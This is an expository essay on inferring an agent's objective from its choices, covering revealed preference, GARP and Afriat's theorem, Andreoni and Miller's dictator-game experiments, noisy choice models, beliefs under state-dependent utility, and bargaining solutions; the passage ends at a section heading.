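# When choices reveal an agent's objective: identifiability in bargaining and preference tests

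## What it means to identify an objective from choices

Economists try to infer what shoppers want from what they buy, and computer scientists try to infer the objective of a driver, a robot or a language model from what it does. In both cases, the *objective* is whatever the observer takes the agent's choices to maximise. It may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each step along the way. Different objectives can produce the same choices. An objective is *identifiable* when the observed choices, together with stated assumptions about how the agent chooses, fit that objective and no other.

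Suppose an agent picks A, which pays the agent and a stranger $5 each, over B, which pays the agent $6 and the stranger $1. The agent may want the largest total ($10 against $7), the smallest gap between the two payments ($0 against $5), or the largest payment for the stranger ($5 against $1). All three objectives favor A, so this choice cannot distinguish them, no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

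Choices from different menus can show whether an agent wants to maximise the total payment, minimise the gap between its own payment and a stranger's, or maximise the stranger's payment. Suppose the agent chooses $4 each over $9 for itself and $3 for the stranger. An agent maximising the total would have taken the uneven split, while the other two objectives favour the even one. Suppose it then chooses $5 for itself and $8 for the stranger over $4 each. An agent minimising the gap would have kept $4 each, so of the three objectives, only maximising the stranger's payment is consistent with both choices.

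But that list of three was arbitrary. An agent that maximises the smaller of the two payments would have made the same choices. So would an agent that maximises its own payment plus *w* times the stranger's, for any *w* above 5. Whether three choices identify the objective therefore depends on which objectives the observer considers.

### The vocabulary

*Choice data* are a record of the menus an agent faced and what it picked from each. A *choice model* is the assumed rule that turns an objective and beliefs into choices. Under exact maximisation, the agent always picks the option with the highest value. Under noisy maximisation, it picks the better option more often than the worse one, and does so more reliably as the difference in value grows. An observer can therefore draw different conclusions from the same record depending on the choice model. If someone drinks tea on seven mornings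 out of ten and coffee on the other three, exact maximisation implies that the person is indifferent between the two or that their tastes changed over that time. Under noisy maximisation, a simpler explanation is possible, which is that the person likes tea somewhat more.

The remaining terms come from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of the word "identification". It defines an unknown quantity as identified if unlimited data of the available type would be enough to determine it. The question of identification therefore comes before the question of sample size.

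Two objectives are *observationally equivalent* when no data of the given kind can distinguish them. In Lewbel's formal version, some complete pattern of data could have arisen under either objective, with the other unknowns in the model free to differ. This freedom matters for choices because the agent's beliefs are usually among those unknowns. The *identified set* contains all the objectives that fit the data under the stated assumptions, and *point identification* means that it contains only one, up to harmless rescaling. After three picks in the money example, an observer who considers only the three original objectives has one left, while an observer who allows every weighted sum of the two payments has an identified set that contains all weights above 5.

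Inferring an objective from data requires assumptions. Lewbel notes that even in randomised experiments, researchers have to rule out problems such as measurement error and subjects dropping out. He also recounts what seems to be the first recognition of the standard textbook case. In 1915 the economist Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Both readings fit the same prices and quantities but differed in which curve they assumed had moved.

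### Testability, identification and transfer

People often run together three questions about a fitted objective.

*Testability* concerns whether any objective fits the data. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, no fixed ranking of the three drinks fits those choices, because tea would have to rank above itself. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out similar cycles in purchases from budgets. Such tests assess the objective and the choice model together, since a noisy maximiser with a fixed ranking could produce a cycle by accident.

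*Identification* concerns how many objectives fit an agent's choices, and passing a consistency test does little to determine that number. The agent in the money example never contradicted itself, but infinitely many weights fit its choices.

*Transfer* concerns whether the fitted objective predicts choices in new situations. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on economists' usual method. The researcher observes choices from some menus, picks a family of utility functions, and estimates which member fits best. The researcher then predicts the choice from an unobserved menu by finding the option that maximises the fitted function. The prediction depends on the assumption that the same function still applies.

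Good transfer does not require point identification. Suppose the agent from the money example can either keep $10 and give the stranger $2, or keep $3 and give the stranger $4. Every weight above 5 favours the second option, and so does maximising the smaller payment, so the observer can predict the choice without knowing which objective is right. If the options are instead $20 and $4 or $3 and $6, the observer can't predict the choice, because a weight of 6 favours the first option and a weight of 10 favours the second.

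Point identification also does not guarantee that the identified preferences will predict choices in new situations. Beck discusses an agent who usually drinks coffee because she prefers the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. Observing her for a month of mornings without meetings would establish beyond doubt that she ranks coffee above tea, but a prediction that she would drink coffee on the day of the meeting would be wrong.

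### Ordinal and cardinal utility

How much a utility function tells us depends on which choices the observer can see. The three utility functions below assign numbers to the same three pieces of fruit.

| Option | *u* | *v* = *u*² | 10*u* + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 9 | 35 |
| Pear | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| Plum | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Each column ranks apple above pear and pear above plum, so an agent that maximises *u* picks the same fruit from every menu as one that maximises *v*. If the menus contain only fruit, the two functions are observationally equivalent, and so is any other function that keeps the order. Utility in this sense is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information.

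*Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the relative size of the gaps. The pear lies halfway between plum and apple on *u*, but only three-eighths of the way up on *v*. Gambles can reveal this difference. Suppose an agent that goes by average utility, called expected utility, can choose either a pear for certain or a coin toss that yields an apple on heads and a plum on tails. On *u* the toss averages 2, the same as the pear, so the agent is indifferent. On *v* the toss averages 5 and the pear is worth 4, so the agent takes the toss.

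The last column gives the same choices as *u*, since the toss averages 25, the same as the pear's value. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) doesn't change any of these choices. Choices among gambles therefore fix a utility function only up to such a transformation, and most economists would attach no meaning to the claim that one outcome has twice the utility of another (Dietrich and List 2016, *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*).

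Economists began with a less modest view. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces consumer theory from the 1870s, when utility was cardinal and stood for felt pleasure and pain, to the 1930s and 1940s. By then, economists still assumed that consumers maximise utility, but they no longer equated it with pleasure or treated the size of differences in utility as meaningful. They made these changes partly to bring the theory closer to what anyone could observe. On Hands's account, they never agreed on exactly what the theory's observable content was.

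### Where the ambiguity comes from

Four sources of ambiguity recur. The first is rescaling, because many sets of numbers can represent the same pattern of choice. Scores of 2 and 1 describe a diner who always orders soup over salad just as well as scores of 200 and 100. The second is unknown beliefs, because the agent may have seen the options differently from the observer. In an example that Beck takes up, Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. The third is an unknown decision rule, because the agent may not have been maximising in the way the observer assumes. A shopper who grabs the first jar of coffee under $5 can leave with the same jar as one who compared the whole shelf. The fourth is unobserved situations, which leave parts of the objective without any evidence. If an office machine serves only tea and coffee, its use doesn't show who would have liked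 cocoa.

Rescaling the numbers does not affect predictions about one agent. According to Dietrich and List, the problem arises when the numbers are used to measure satisfaction or are compared between people. The other three can all make a prediction wrong. Someone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will misjudge her next meal. The hurried shopper and the careful one will choose differently once the shop rearranges its shelves. More data of the same kind may not help, because an experimenter learns only about the conditions that the experiment can create. Lewbel gives the example of a researcher who chooses the temperature for each run but cannot choose a million degrees.

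### Two readings of utility

Revealed preference theory grew out of unease about utility, which nobody could observe. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of demand still contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from behaviour instead. His core idea was that choices should be consistent, so that someone who picks A when B is available should pick B only when A is not. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency condition recovers everything ordinal utility theory implies about demand, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Beck remarks that a programme meant to remove utility from economics thus produced tools for deriving it. Historians disagree about how strongly Samuelson wanted to remove utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not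 a behaviorist*, reviewed what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student and concluded that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938.

The programme led to a behavioural view of utility, in which a utility function is a compact description of choices and means nothing beyond the choices it predicts. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of this view under the name "mindless economics". They held that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. The opposing, mentalist view is that utility is something real in the agent that causes the choices.

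Dietrich and List, who take the mentalist side, separate two claims that are often combined: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that choices are all this evidence is about. A person can accept the first claim and still think that choices are evidence of a real preference, much as physicists infer electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List argue that scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that whatever their best theories posit is real, and that the best theories of choice posit preferences and beliefs. They allow an exception where there is independent reason to doubt the theory. This exception is broad for anyone who suspects that a particular agent follows rules of thumb and maximises nothing.

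One of two recurring objections to the behavioural reading is that if preferences were just choices, an observer could tell Sam's preference from her choice of a spoonful of wasabi alone, and the observer can't. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that the observer must use some of the agent's mental states, including beliefs, to describe the options, but maintains that preference itself can stay behavioural. On this account, Sam chose "what she took to be avocado", so her choice doesn't imply a preference for wasabi. The reply works, but the observer still has to work out what Sam believed, now in order to describe her options.

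The other objection is that a preference can't cause a choice if it is only a pattern of choice. Saying that a diner ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it would then mean only that she ordered it because she orders it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes a particular view of explanation. She offers a unificationist view instead, in which a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few common patterns.

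Dietrich and List grant that if an agent's choices over a fixed set of riskless options are fully consistent and the observer knows all of them, exactly one ranking fits and it adds nothing to the choices. In that case, identifying the agent's objective adds little for someone who only wants to predict the agent. But these conditions rarely hold. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who likes large apples and takes them at home. At a dinner party, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, because the guest prefers medium to small in the first and reverses that order in the second.

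The guest may be following a rule against taking the largest of anything, or may want the host's good opinion. Either account explains both picks, but they imply different behaviour when the host leaves the room. The rule-follower would still pass over the largest apple, while the approval-seeker might well take it. An observer who treats utility as a summary of choices has two summaries that fit equally well, and must wait for a choice that separates them. If the observer instead treats utility as a cause of choices, they can meanwhile look at the guest's behaviour in unrelated matters, or ask the guest, if the guest can be trusted to answer truthfully.

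## What people's choices between budgets and gambles reveal

An experimenter who sets the menus can look for a choice that separates two objectives instead of waiting for such a choice to arise. She can change prices, offer gambles, or repeat a question to see how often the answer changes. Economists have used all three methods with human subjects, and the methods reveal different parts of an objective.

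### A consistency test with numbers

A budget is a menu in which more of one good means less of another at a fixed rate. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) built budgets for generosity from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Each subject divided tokens with an anonymous stranger, and a token could be worth more to one of them than to the other. In one budget, the subject had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she kept it or 1 point to the stranger if she passed it on. Another budget, also with 40 tokens, reversed these values, so she gave up 1 point for every 3 the stranger received.

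Suppose a subject passes 35 tokens when giving is expensive, leaving 15 points for herself and 35 for the stranger, but passes only 5 when giving is cheap, leaving 35 for herself and 15 for the stranger. On the expensive budget she could have chosen 45 for herself and 25 for the stranger, which gives both people more than 35 and 15. If more for both is always better, her choice implies she ranks 15 and 35 above 35 and 15. On the cheap budget she could have chosen 25 and 45, which gives both people more than 15 and 35, so that choice implies the opposite ranking. No utility function that rises with both payments fits both choices.

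GARP rules out this pattern and longer cycles of the same kind. Economists call A *directly revealed preferred* to B if the agent chose A when she could afford B, and *indirectly revealed preferred* if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B in either way, GARP requires that the agent never chose B when A cost less than her budget. She may still choose B when A would cost exactly her budget, because she may be indifferent between the two.

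Afriat's theorem says that choices from budgets need to meet no other condition. Take a finite list of choices in which the agent picked bundle *xᵢ* at prices *pᵢ*. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of them if and only if they satisfy GARP. (Concave means, roughly, that returns diminish.) To build such a function, an analyst looks for a number *uᵢ* and a positive weight *λᵢ* for each choice, such that for every pair of choices

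*uⱼ* ≤ *uᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*pᵢ*·*xⱼ* − *pᵢ*·*xᵢ*),

where *pᵢ*·*xⱼ* is what bundle *xⱼ* costs at prices *pᵢ*. Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds. The utility of any bundle *x* is then the smallest of the values *uᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*pᵢ*·*x* − *pᵢ*·*xᵢ*).

### Why many utilities pass

Another subject might keep half her tokens on both budgets. She would then get 60 points and the stranger 20 when tokens are worth more to her, and she would get 20 and the stranger 60 when tokens are worth more to the stranger. If *s* is her points and *o* is the stranger's, the product *s* × *o* fits both choices. Afriat's method, with the same *u* and a weight of 1 for both choices, yields the smaller of *s*/3 + *o* and *s* + *o*/3. This function also fits both choices.

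Now give her 60 tokens, each worth 2 points to her or 1 to the stranger. If she maximises the product, she will keep 30 tokens, for 60 points against 30. If she maximises the other function, she will keep 20, for 40 points each. Given her two earlier consistent choices, GARP rules out only one of the 61 possible divisions, which is keeping all 60 tokens. That would give her 120 points and the stranger none. She already passed over that outcome on the expensive budget when she chose 60 points for herself and 20 for the stranger, and she could now buy 60 and 20 with 10 tokens to spare.

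Some features of an agent's objective stay hidden however many choices the observer records. Afriat's method always produces a concave function, so no finite set of budget choices can show that a consistent agent's utility isn't concave. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) attribute this to what they call partial observability. The observer sees which option the agent chose, but not which others she would have liked equally well.

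### What more choices add

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert mainly ask when the rankings that fit an agent's choices narrow to one as the choices accumulate. They study choices between pairs of options, which are more common than budgets in laboratory experiments. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, more and more pairs. At each stage she may adopt any ranking that fits his choices so far and belongs to a class she fixed in advance. If Bob's own ranking is in that class, then under certain conditions her rankings converge to his, no matter which fitting ranking she adopts at each stage.

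The result assumes that Alice's options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that she eventually compares every pair of options she uses. It also assumes that the rankings in her class are *locally strict*: whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there are options *x′* and *y′*, arbitrarily close to *x* and *y* respectively, such that *x′* is strictly better than *y′*. This excludes complete indifference, which would fit any record because an indifferent Bob could pick anything.

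The class must also be closed, meaning that no sequence of rankings inside it converges to one outside it. Suppose the options are amounts of money from $0 to $1, Bob prefers more, and Alice tests only amounts above zero. After any number of choices, she can still fit the data with a ranking that puts $0 level with $1. In that ranking, utility falls steeply from $0 to a low point below the smallest amount she has tested, then rises until $1. As she tests smaller amounts, the low point moves towards zero but never disappears, so Alice never learns how Bob ranks $0. This problem does not arise if she assumes from the start that Bob prefers more money to less and that his preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

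Chambers and colleagues also allow Bob to make mistakes, provided he picks the option he prefers more than half the time. Alice then adopts the ranking that contradicts the fewest of his choices. If the pairs are drawn at random, this ranking converges to Bob's, and she doesn't need to know how often he errs or on which pairs. She does need a large sample, and for gambles the number of choices that their proof requires rises steeply with the number of prizes. Andreu Mas-Colell proved a comparable convergence result for budgets in 1978, under an extra condition on how purchases respond to income.

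### Dictator games with a price on giving

Subjects in real experiments make far too few choices to approach any limit. Andreoni and Miller recruited 176 students from economics courses and gave most of them eight budgets and the rest 11. Subjects had between 40 and 100 tokens to divide, each worth 1 to 4 points to whoever received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and carried it out with another subject as the recipient. When a token was worth the same to both people, subjects gave away 23 per cent on average, close to what earlier dictator games had found.

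Eighteen of the 176 subjects, about 10 per cent, violated GARP at least once, but for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation. Andreoni and Miller measured severity with Afriat's index, the fraction to which an analyst must shrink the budgets to remove the violations. In the worked violation above, the index is two-thirds, because each bundle cost two-thirds of the budget from which the subject chose the other. Andreoni and Miller adopted a threshold of 0.95, and only three subjects scored below it. Their headline claim that over 98 per cent of subjects were consistent with utility maximisation depends on that threshold, and the figure falls to about 90 per cent if no violations are allowed.

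The strength of this evidence depends on how easily someone without any objective could pass the test. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who picked points on each budget line at random. With eight budgets, 78 per cent violated the axioms, and with 11 budgets, 95 per cent did. The real subjects did far better as a group. But about one random chooser in five would have passed the eight-budget test, so a pass from a single subject is modest evidence that she was maximising anything.

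*Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* reports more violations of GARP than earlier experiments found. It attributes them to subjects responding too little to the price of their own payment relative to the other person's, and the choices become consistent when the prices are suitably adjusted. If this explanation is right, a subject can have a stable objective and still fail GARP, because the analyst has assumed that she responds fully to the stated prices.

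Andreoni and Miller then asked which utility functions the subjects had. Seventy-six subjects, or 43 per cent, behaved exactly as one of three simple functions predicts. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other subjects to whichever of the three came closest to that subject's choices.

| Fitted objective | What the subject did | Exact fits | Share of all subjects, by closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
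| Own payment | Kept every token | 40 | 47.2% |
| Smaller of the two payments | Equalised the payments | 25 | 30.4% |
| Total of the two payments | Gave each token to whoever gained more from it | 11 | 22.4% |

Even when an objective fits a subject's choices exactly, other objectives remain possible. The best rate, offered only in the last session, gave the stranger 4 points for each point the giver gave up. Someone who values a stranger's point at a fifth of her own would keep every token at that rate but would give at 6 for 1. Andreoni and Miller acknowledge that a subject they call perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices.

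The 11 subjects who seemed to maximise the total raise a similar doubt. Whenever a token was worth different amounts to the two people, it was worth at least twice as much to one as to the other. Maximising one's own payment plus *w* times the stranger's therefore predicts the same choices for any *w* between ½ and 2. Choices on budgets where a token was worth the same to both people can narrow that range. On those budgets, six subjects kept everything, which fits any *w* from ½ up to 1. One gave everything away, which fits any *w* from 1 to 2. Three divided the tokens evenly, and the last divided a $6 sum evenly but kept all of a $10 sum.

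The 25 subjects who equalised may have wanted to make the smaller payment as large as possible, or they may only have wanted to avoid a gap. Both objectives lead to the equal division on every budget described so far. To distinguish them, Andreoni and Miller added a task in the last session. They fixed the division of the tokens, for example at 10 for the subject and 130 for the stranger, and let the subject decide how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Someone who wants to raise the smaller payment will choose 10 cents, while someone who only wants to close the gap will choose 0, so that both get nothing.

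Only one of the 34 subjects in that session ever chose 0, and 88 per cent of all choices were at the maximum. Choosing purely to close the gap was therefore very rare. Eight subjects lowered the value at least once, mostly when the stranger held the larger share, so some people will give up money to avoid falling far behind. Utility functions that always rise with both payments cannot describe these eight subjects, and the choices of four of them didn't fit even a looser requirement.

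For the 57 per cent without an exact fit, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible function,

*U* = [*a* *s*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) *o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *a* is the weight on the subject's own payment, and *ρ* measures how readily they trade one payment against the other. When *ρ* = 1, the function is a weighted sum of the two payments, and as *ρ* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller payment. The estimates pool subjects by type, so they describe groups and may fit no individual well. The estimate of *a* was 0.76 for the nearly selfish group and 0.58 for the group close to maximising the total. The near-equalisers had a *ρ* of −0.35, compared with more than 0.6 in the other two groups.

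These functions transferred fairly well to some new settings. They predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of players would cooperate in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, a game in which defecting always pays the individual more, and 20 per cent had cooperated. Their predictions would have been less accurate for two dictator-game studies that used a double-blind procedure, so that the experimenter didn't know who gave what. Subjects there gave away 9 and 15 per cent, and Andreoni and Miller left both studies out of the comparison because the procedure seemed to change the situation. A utility function defined only over two payments predicts the same generosity whether or not anyone is watching, so it leaves out something that influenced these subjects.

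### Gambles and the size of differences

Choices from budgets yield a ranking of bundles, and gambles add information about the gaps between them. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and maximises expected utility. The experimenter offers her B for certain, or a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and takes B when *p* is close to 0, so at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is 0.7, then

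*u*(B) = 0.7 *u*(A) + 0.3 *u*(C).

B is at 0.7 on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0, and at 155 on a scale where A is 200 and C is 50. On both scales, B lies 70 per cent of the way from C to A.

This explains why expected-utility choices determine utility only up to a positive affine transformation. Once the observer assigns utilities to A and C, with A's higher, indifference points determine the utility of every other outcome. Choices can't determine the first two utilities, because replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*, changes each gamble's expected utility from *V* to *aV* + *b*, which preserves the order of the gambles. The scale is therefore a convention. Chambers and colleagues, for instance, make the utilities sum to zero and their squares sum to one.

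They also point out that an experimenter needn't test the full range of gambles. An expected-utility maximiser trades the chance of one prize against the chance of another at the same rate everywhere, so enough comparisons among gambles with nearly equal odds also determine how she ranks gambles in which one prize is almost certain. This inference relies entirely on the assumption that she maximises expected utility. Someone who treats a 70 per cent chance as if it were 60 per cent would make the same choice between B and the gamble, but her utility for B would be 0.6, not 0.7.

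Further gambles can show that the choice model is wrong. If B has a utility of 0.7, a coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The agent should be indifferent between the toss and a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of A and a 15 per cent chance of C. If she is not, she doesn't maximise expected utility on this scale, and 0.7 can't be interpreted as her utility for B.

Her choices are ambiguous in a second way, even if she passes every such check. Let A be $100, B $40 and C nothing. The gamble pays $70 on average, yet she values it no more than $40. Each extra dollar may mean less to her than the last, or she may dislike risk itself. Expected utility represents both with the same curve, so we cannot distinguish them from her choices among gambles.

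Uniqueness up to scale doesn't guarantee that estimates improve as data accumulate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) note in *Recovering utility* that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices while converging to one that does not describe the agent at all. For example, an analyst could start with a correct utility function and halve all its values after each new choice. Every function in the sequence would describe the agent perfectly, but the values would shrink towards zero, and a function that is zero everywhere describes an agent who is indifferent between everything. Holding two reference values fixed prevents this particular failure. For gambles over money, Chambers and colleagues prove that recovery works in expected utility and several rival models, provided the agent always prefers a gamble that pays more in every circumstance.

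### Noise and scale

A real subject rarely switches cleanly at 0.7. Near that point she takes the gamble on some occasions and B on others. A standard way to describe this is the logit model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*[*u*(A) − *u*(B)])).

The number *β* is the precision of choice. At *β* = 0 the agent picks at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility. *β* and the utility difference appear in the formula only as a product, so choices can reveal only that product. The two agents below have different utilities and different precision, but nobody could tell them apart by their choices among these three options.

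| Agent | *u*(A), *u*(B), *u*(C) | *β* | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preferences, careful choices | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Strong preferences, careless choices | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% |

Analysts usually remove the ambiguity by convention. They set *β* to 1, which measures utility in units of noise, or they fix the utilities of two outcomes and estimate *β* on that scale. Either convention is harmless for predicting one agent's choices under unchanged conditions, but both can mislead when comparing agents. If Ann picks tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time and Ben does so 73 per cent of the time, a model with *β* fixed at 1 gives Ann twice Ben's utility gap between the two drinks. She may have a stronger preference for tea, or she may only be more attentive when she orders. The same doubt applies to utilities that researchers fit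 to a language model's answers.

Ratios of gaps can still be recovered, as long as precision stays the same across menus. In both rows of the table, B is exactly halfway between A and C. Noisy choices therefore reveal something about the size of gaps even without gambles, which exact maximisation never does. But this information comes from the assumed shape of the noise. The probit model, which replaces the logit formula with a normal distribution, also places B halfway given the two 73 per cent figures, but it predicts that the subject will choose A over C 89 per cent of the time instead of 88. An experimenter would need thousands of repetitions to detect the difference. If the subject concentrates harder on some pairs than on others, even the ratios are unreliable.

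The estimator in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* avoids these assumptions, since it requires only that the agent pick the preferred option more often than not. But it recovers only a ranking, not how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. This limitation matters little for an expected-utility maximiser who chooses between gambles, because her ranking of the gambles already determines the relative sizes of the utility differences between outcomes.

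### Beliefs hidden in bets

The experimenter announced the odds in all these gambles. Many other choices depend on what the agent believes, for instance about tomorrow's weather or what a bargaining partner will accept.

Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain at ½, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains is worth ½ × 2 × 10 = 10 to her, and a ticket that pays $15 if it stays dry is worth ½ × 1 × 15 = 7.5, so she takes the rain ticket. A second agent values a dollar the same whether or not it rains and puts the chance of rain at ⅔. The tickets are worth about 6.7 and 5 to him, so he takes the rain ticket too. Every ticket is worth one and a half times as much to the first agent as to the second, so they will make the same choice on every bet about whether it rains.

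The general case works the same way. Call each way the world might turn out a *state*, and let a bet *f* pay *f*(*s*) in state *s*. With beliefs *p* and a utility that may depend on the state, the bet is worth

*V*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*),

summed over the states. Now pick any positive number *k*(*s*) for each state, and let *K* be the sum of *k*(*s*)*p*(*s*). Define new beliefs and utilities by

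*p*\*(*s*) = *k*(*s*)*p*(*s*)/*K* and *u*\*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*)/*k*(*s*).

This change divides the product of belief and utility in each state by *K*. Every bet's value is therefore divided by *K* too, so the ranking of bets doesn't change. In the rain example, *k* is 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, so *K* is 1.5 and the belief in rain rises from ½ to ⅔.

Since *k* can be any positive number, the bets hardly constrain the belief. An agent who puts rain at 10 per cent and values a dollar 18 times as much when it rains makes the same bets. If someone would pay for either ticket, an observer learns only that she thinks both rain and dry weather are possible. The observer also can't tell from the bets whether she hopes for rain, because adding a constant to her utility in one state changes the value of every bet by the same amount.

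Economists usually restore uniqueness by assuming *state-independent utility*, meaning that a given payment is worth the same in every state. Dividing by different values of *k* would then make the new utility depend on the state, so *k* must be the same in every state, and *p*\* equals *p*. More data cannot replace the assumption. In a model with state-independent utility, the estimated chance of rain would converge to ⅔ for both agents, which would be wrong for the first.

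The obvious objection is that the assumption is often false, especially where beliefs matter most. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A paralysed man's wife privately gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within the year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets on his recovery would make her look more hopeful than she is. The same difficulty arises in insurance, medical decisions and jury verdicts, and in research on wishful thinking, which studies people who care about the facts they are judging. Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better turned up.

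Another objection is that bets cannot test whether utility is state-independent. The first agent in the rain example bets exactly like someone with state-independent utility, so her choices cannot show that her utility depends on the state. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* argues that even when preferences look state-independent, the probabilities that the standard theory derives from them may not be the agent's beliefs.

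The meaning of "the same payment" can also be unclear. Suppose a euro will be worth either $1 or $2, and an agent is indifferent between a ticket paying $2 in the first case and one paying $2 in the second. If each dollar has the same value to her in both cases, she thinks the cases equally likely. But the first ticket pays €2 and the second pays €1. If each euro has the same value to her in both cases, she must think the second case twice as likely as the first. Assuming that a payment has the same value in both cases therefore gives a unique answer about her beliefs in either currency, but the two answers differ.

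Whichever probabilities we get by assuming state-independence will predict the agent's bets, so some theorists reply that the assumption is only a convenient normalisation and none of this matters. Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the forecast, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. The probabilities can also mispredict how the agent will respond to new information. If a forecaster they both trust announces a 50 per cent chance of rain, the first agent will keep taking the rain ticket, while the second will switch to the dry ticket, which is now worth 7.5 to him, against 5 for the rain ticket.

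An announced probability separates the two agents, provided they accept it. Tsakas himself proposes announcing the probability of something else, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he was equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks her to bet on which he received, once assuming that he recovers and once assuming that he does not. His health is fixed under each assumption, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever he received, and her bets reveal her beliefs in the usual way.

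Suppose her bets show that she puts the chance of placebo at 20 per cent if he recovers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. These must average to the announced 50 per cent, so she must give recovery a 25 per cent chance overall. Her chance of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo does nothing, this is also her belief about his chances without any trial, and it matches the 10 per cent that she had kept to herself. Once this belief is known, her ordinary bets on his recovery show how much more a dollar would mean to her if he recovered.

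The method still relies on assumptions that the experimenter cannot check from bets alone. She must accept the announced odds and update her beliefs by the rules of probability. She must also think that the drug makes some difference to his recovery, because otherwise the two conditional figures would be equal and the calculation would fail. Finally, she must not care which treatment he had, given his health. If the drug had side effects that worried her, her bets on the placebo would be as hard to interpret as her bets on his recovery. But the method does let the experimenter look for a proxy that makes this last assumption believable, such as whether a doctor who predicted recovery is an expert or a charlatan.

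## Inferring utilities from negotiated divisions of money

When two people negotiate over money, the division they agree on depends on both of their utility functions, on how they resolve their conflict, and on what each would get if the talks failed. Choices within a budget or between gambles are simpler because one person makes them. Observers of a negotiation often see only the sum and the two shares, but economists still try to infer objectives from such records, for instance in wage talks between firms and unions or in couples' spending. The theories they use predict the final division without describing the offers that led to it, unlike theories of take-it-or-leave-it offers, where it matters who proposes.

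### Three bargaining solutions

Suppose two players divide a sum *y* into shares *x*₁ and *x*₂. If they fail to agree, they receive *d*₁ and *d*₂ instead, a pair called the *disagreement point*. Player 1's utility gain from an agreement is *u*₁(*x*₁) − *u*₁(*d*₁), and player 2's is *u*₂(*x*₂) − *u*₂(*d*₂).

The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The *utilitarian solution* maximises their sum, and the *max-min solution*, also called egalitarian, maximises the smaller gain. John Nash showed in 1950 that only his solution has all four of these properties: the players waste nothing, players in identical positions gain equally, rescaling either utility function does not change the division, and neither does removing divisions that the players would not have chosen.

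An observer who knows the players' utilities can easily tell the three solutions apart. Suppose the players are dividing $9, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Player 1's utility is the square root of the amount he receives, and player 2's utility is the amount she receives.

| Solution | Player 1's share if *u*₁ = √*x* | Player 1's share if *u*₁ = 2√*x* |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $3.00 | $3.00 |
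| Utilitarian | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Max-min | $6.46 | $4.68 |

The last column doubles player 1's utility function. This has no effect on the Nash solution, but it changes the other two because they compare one player's utility with the other's. An experimenter can't make that comparison from gambles, so of these three solutions, only Nash's gives a definite prediction from utilities estimated that way.

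At the Nash solution, one more dollar would raise both gains by the same proportion:

*u*₁′(*x*₁) / [*u*₁(*x*₁) − *u*₁(*d*₁)] = *u*₂′(*x*₂) / [*u*₂(*x*₂) − *u*₂(*d*₂)],

where *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of a further dollar. In the example, both sides equal one-sixth when player 1 has $3. If the left side were larger, moving a little money to player 1 would raise the product.

### Why the same divisions fit all three

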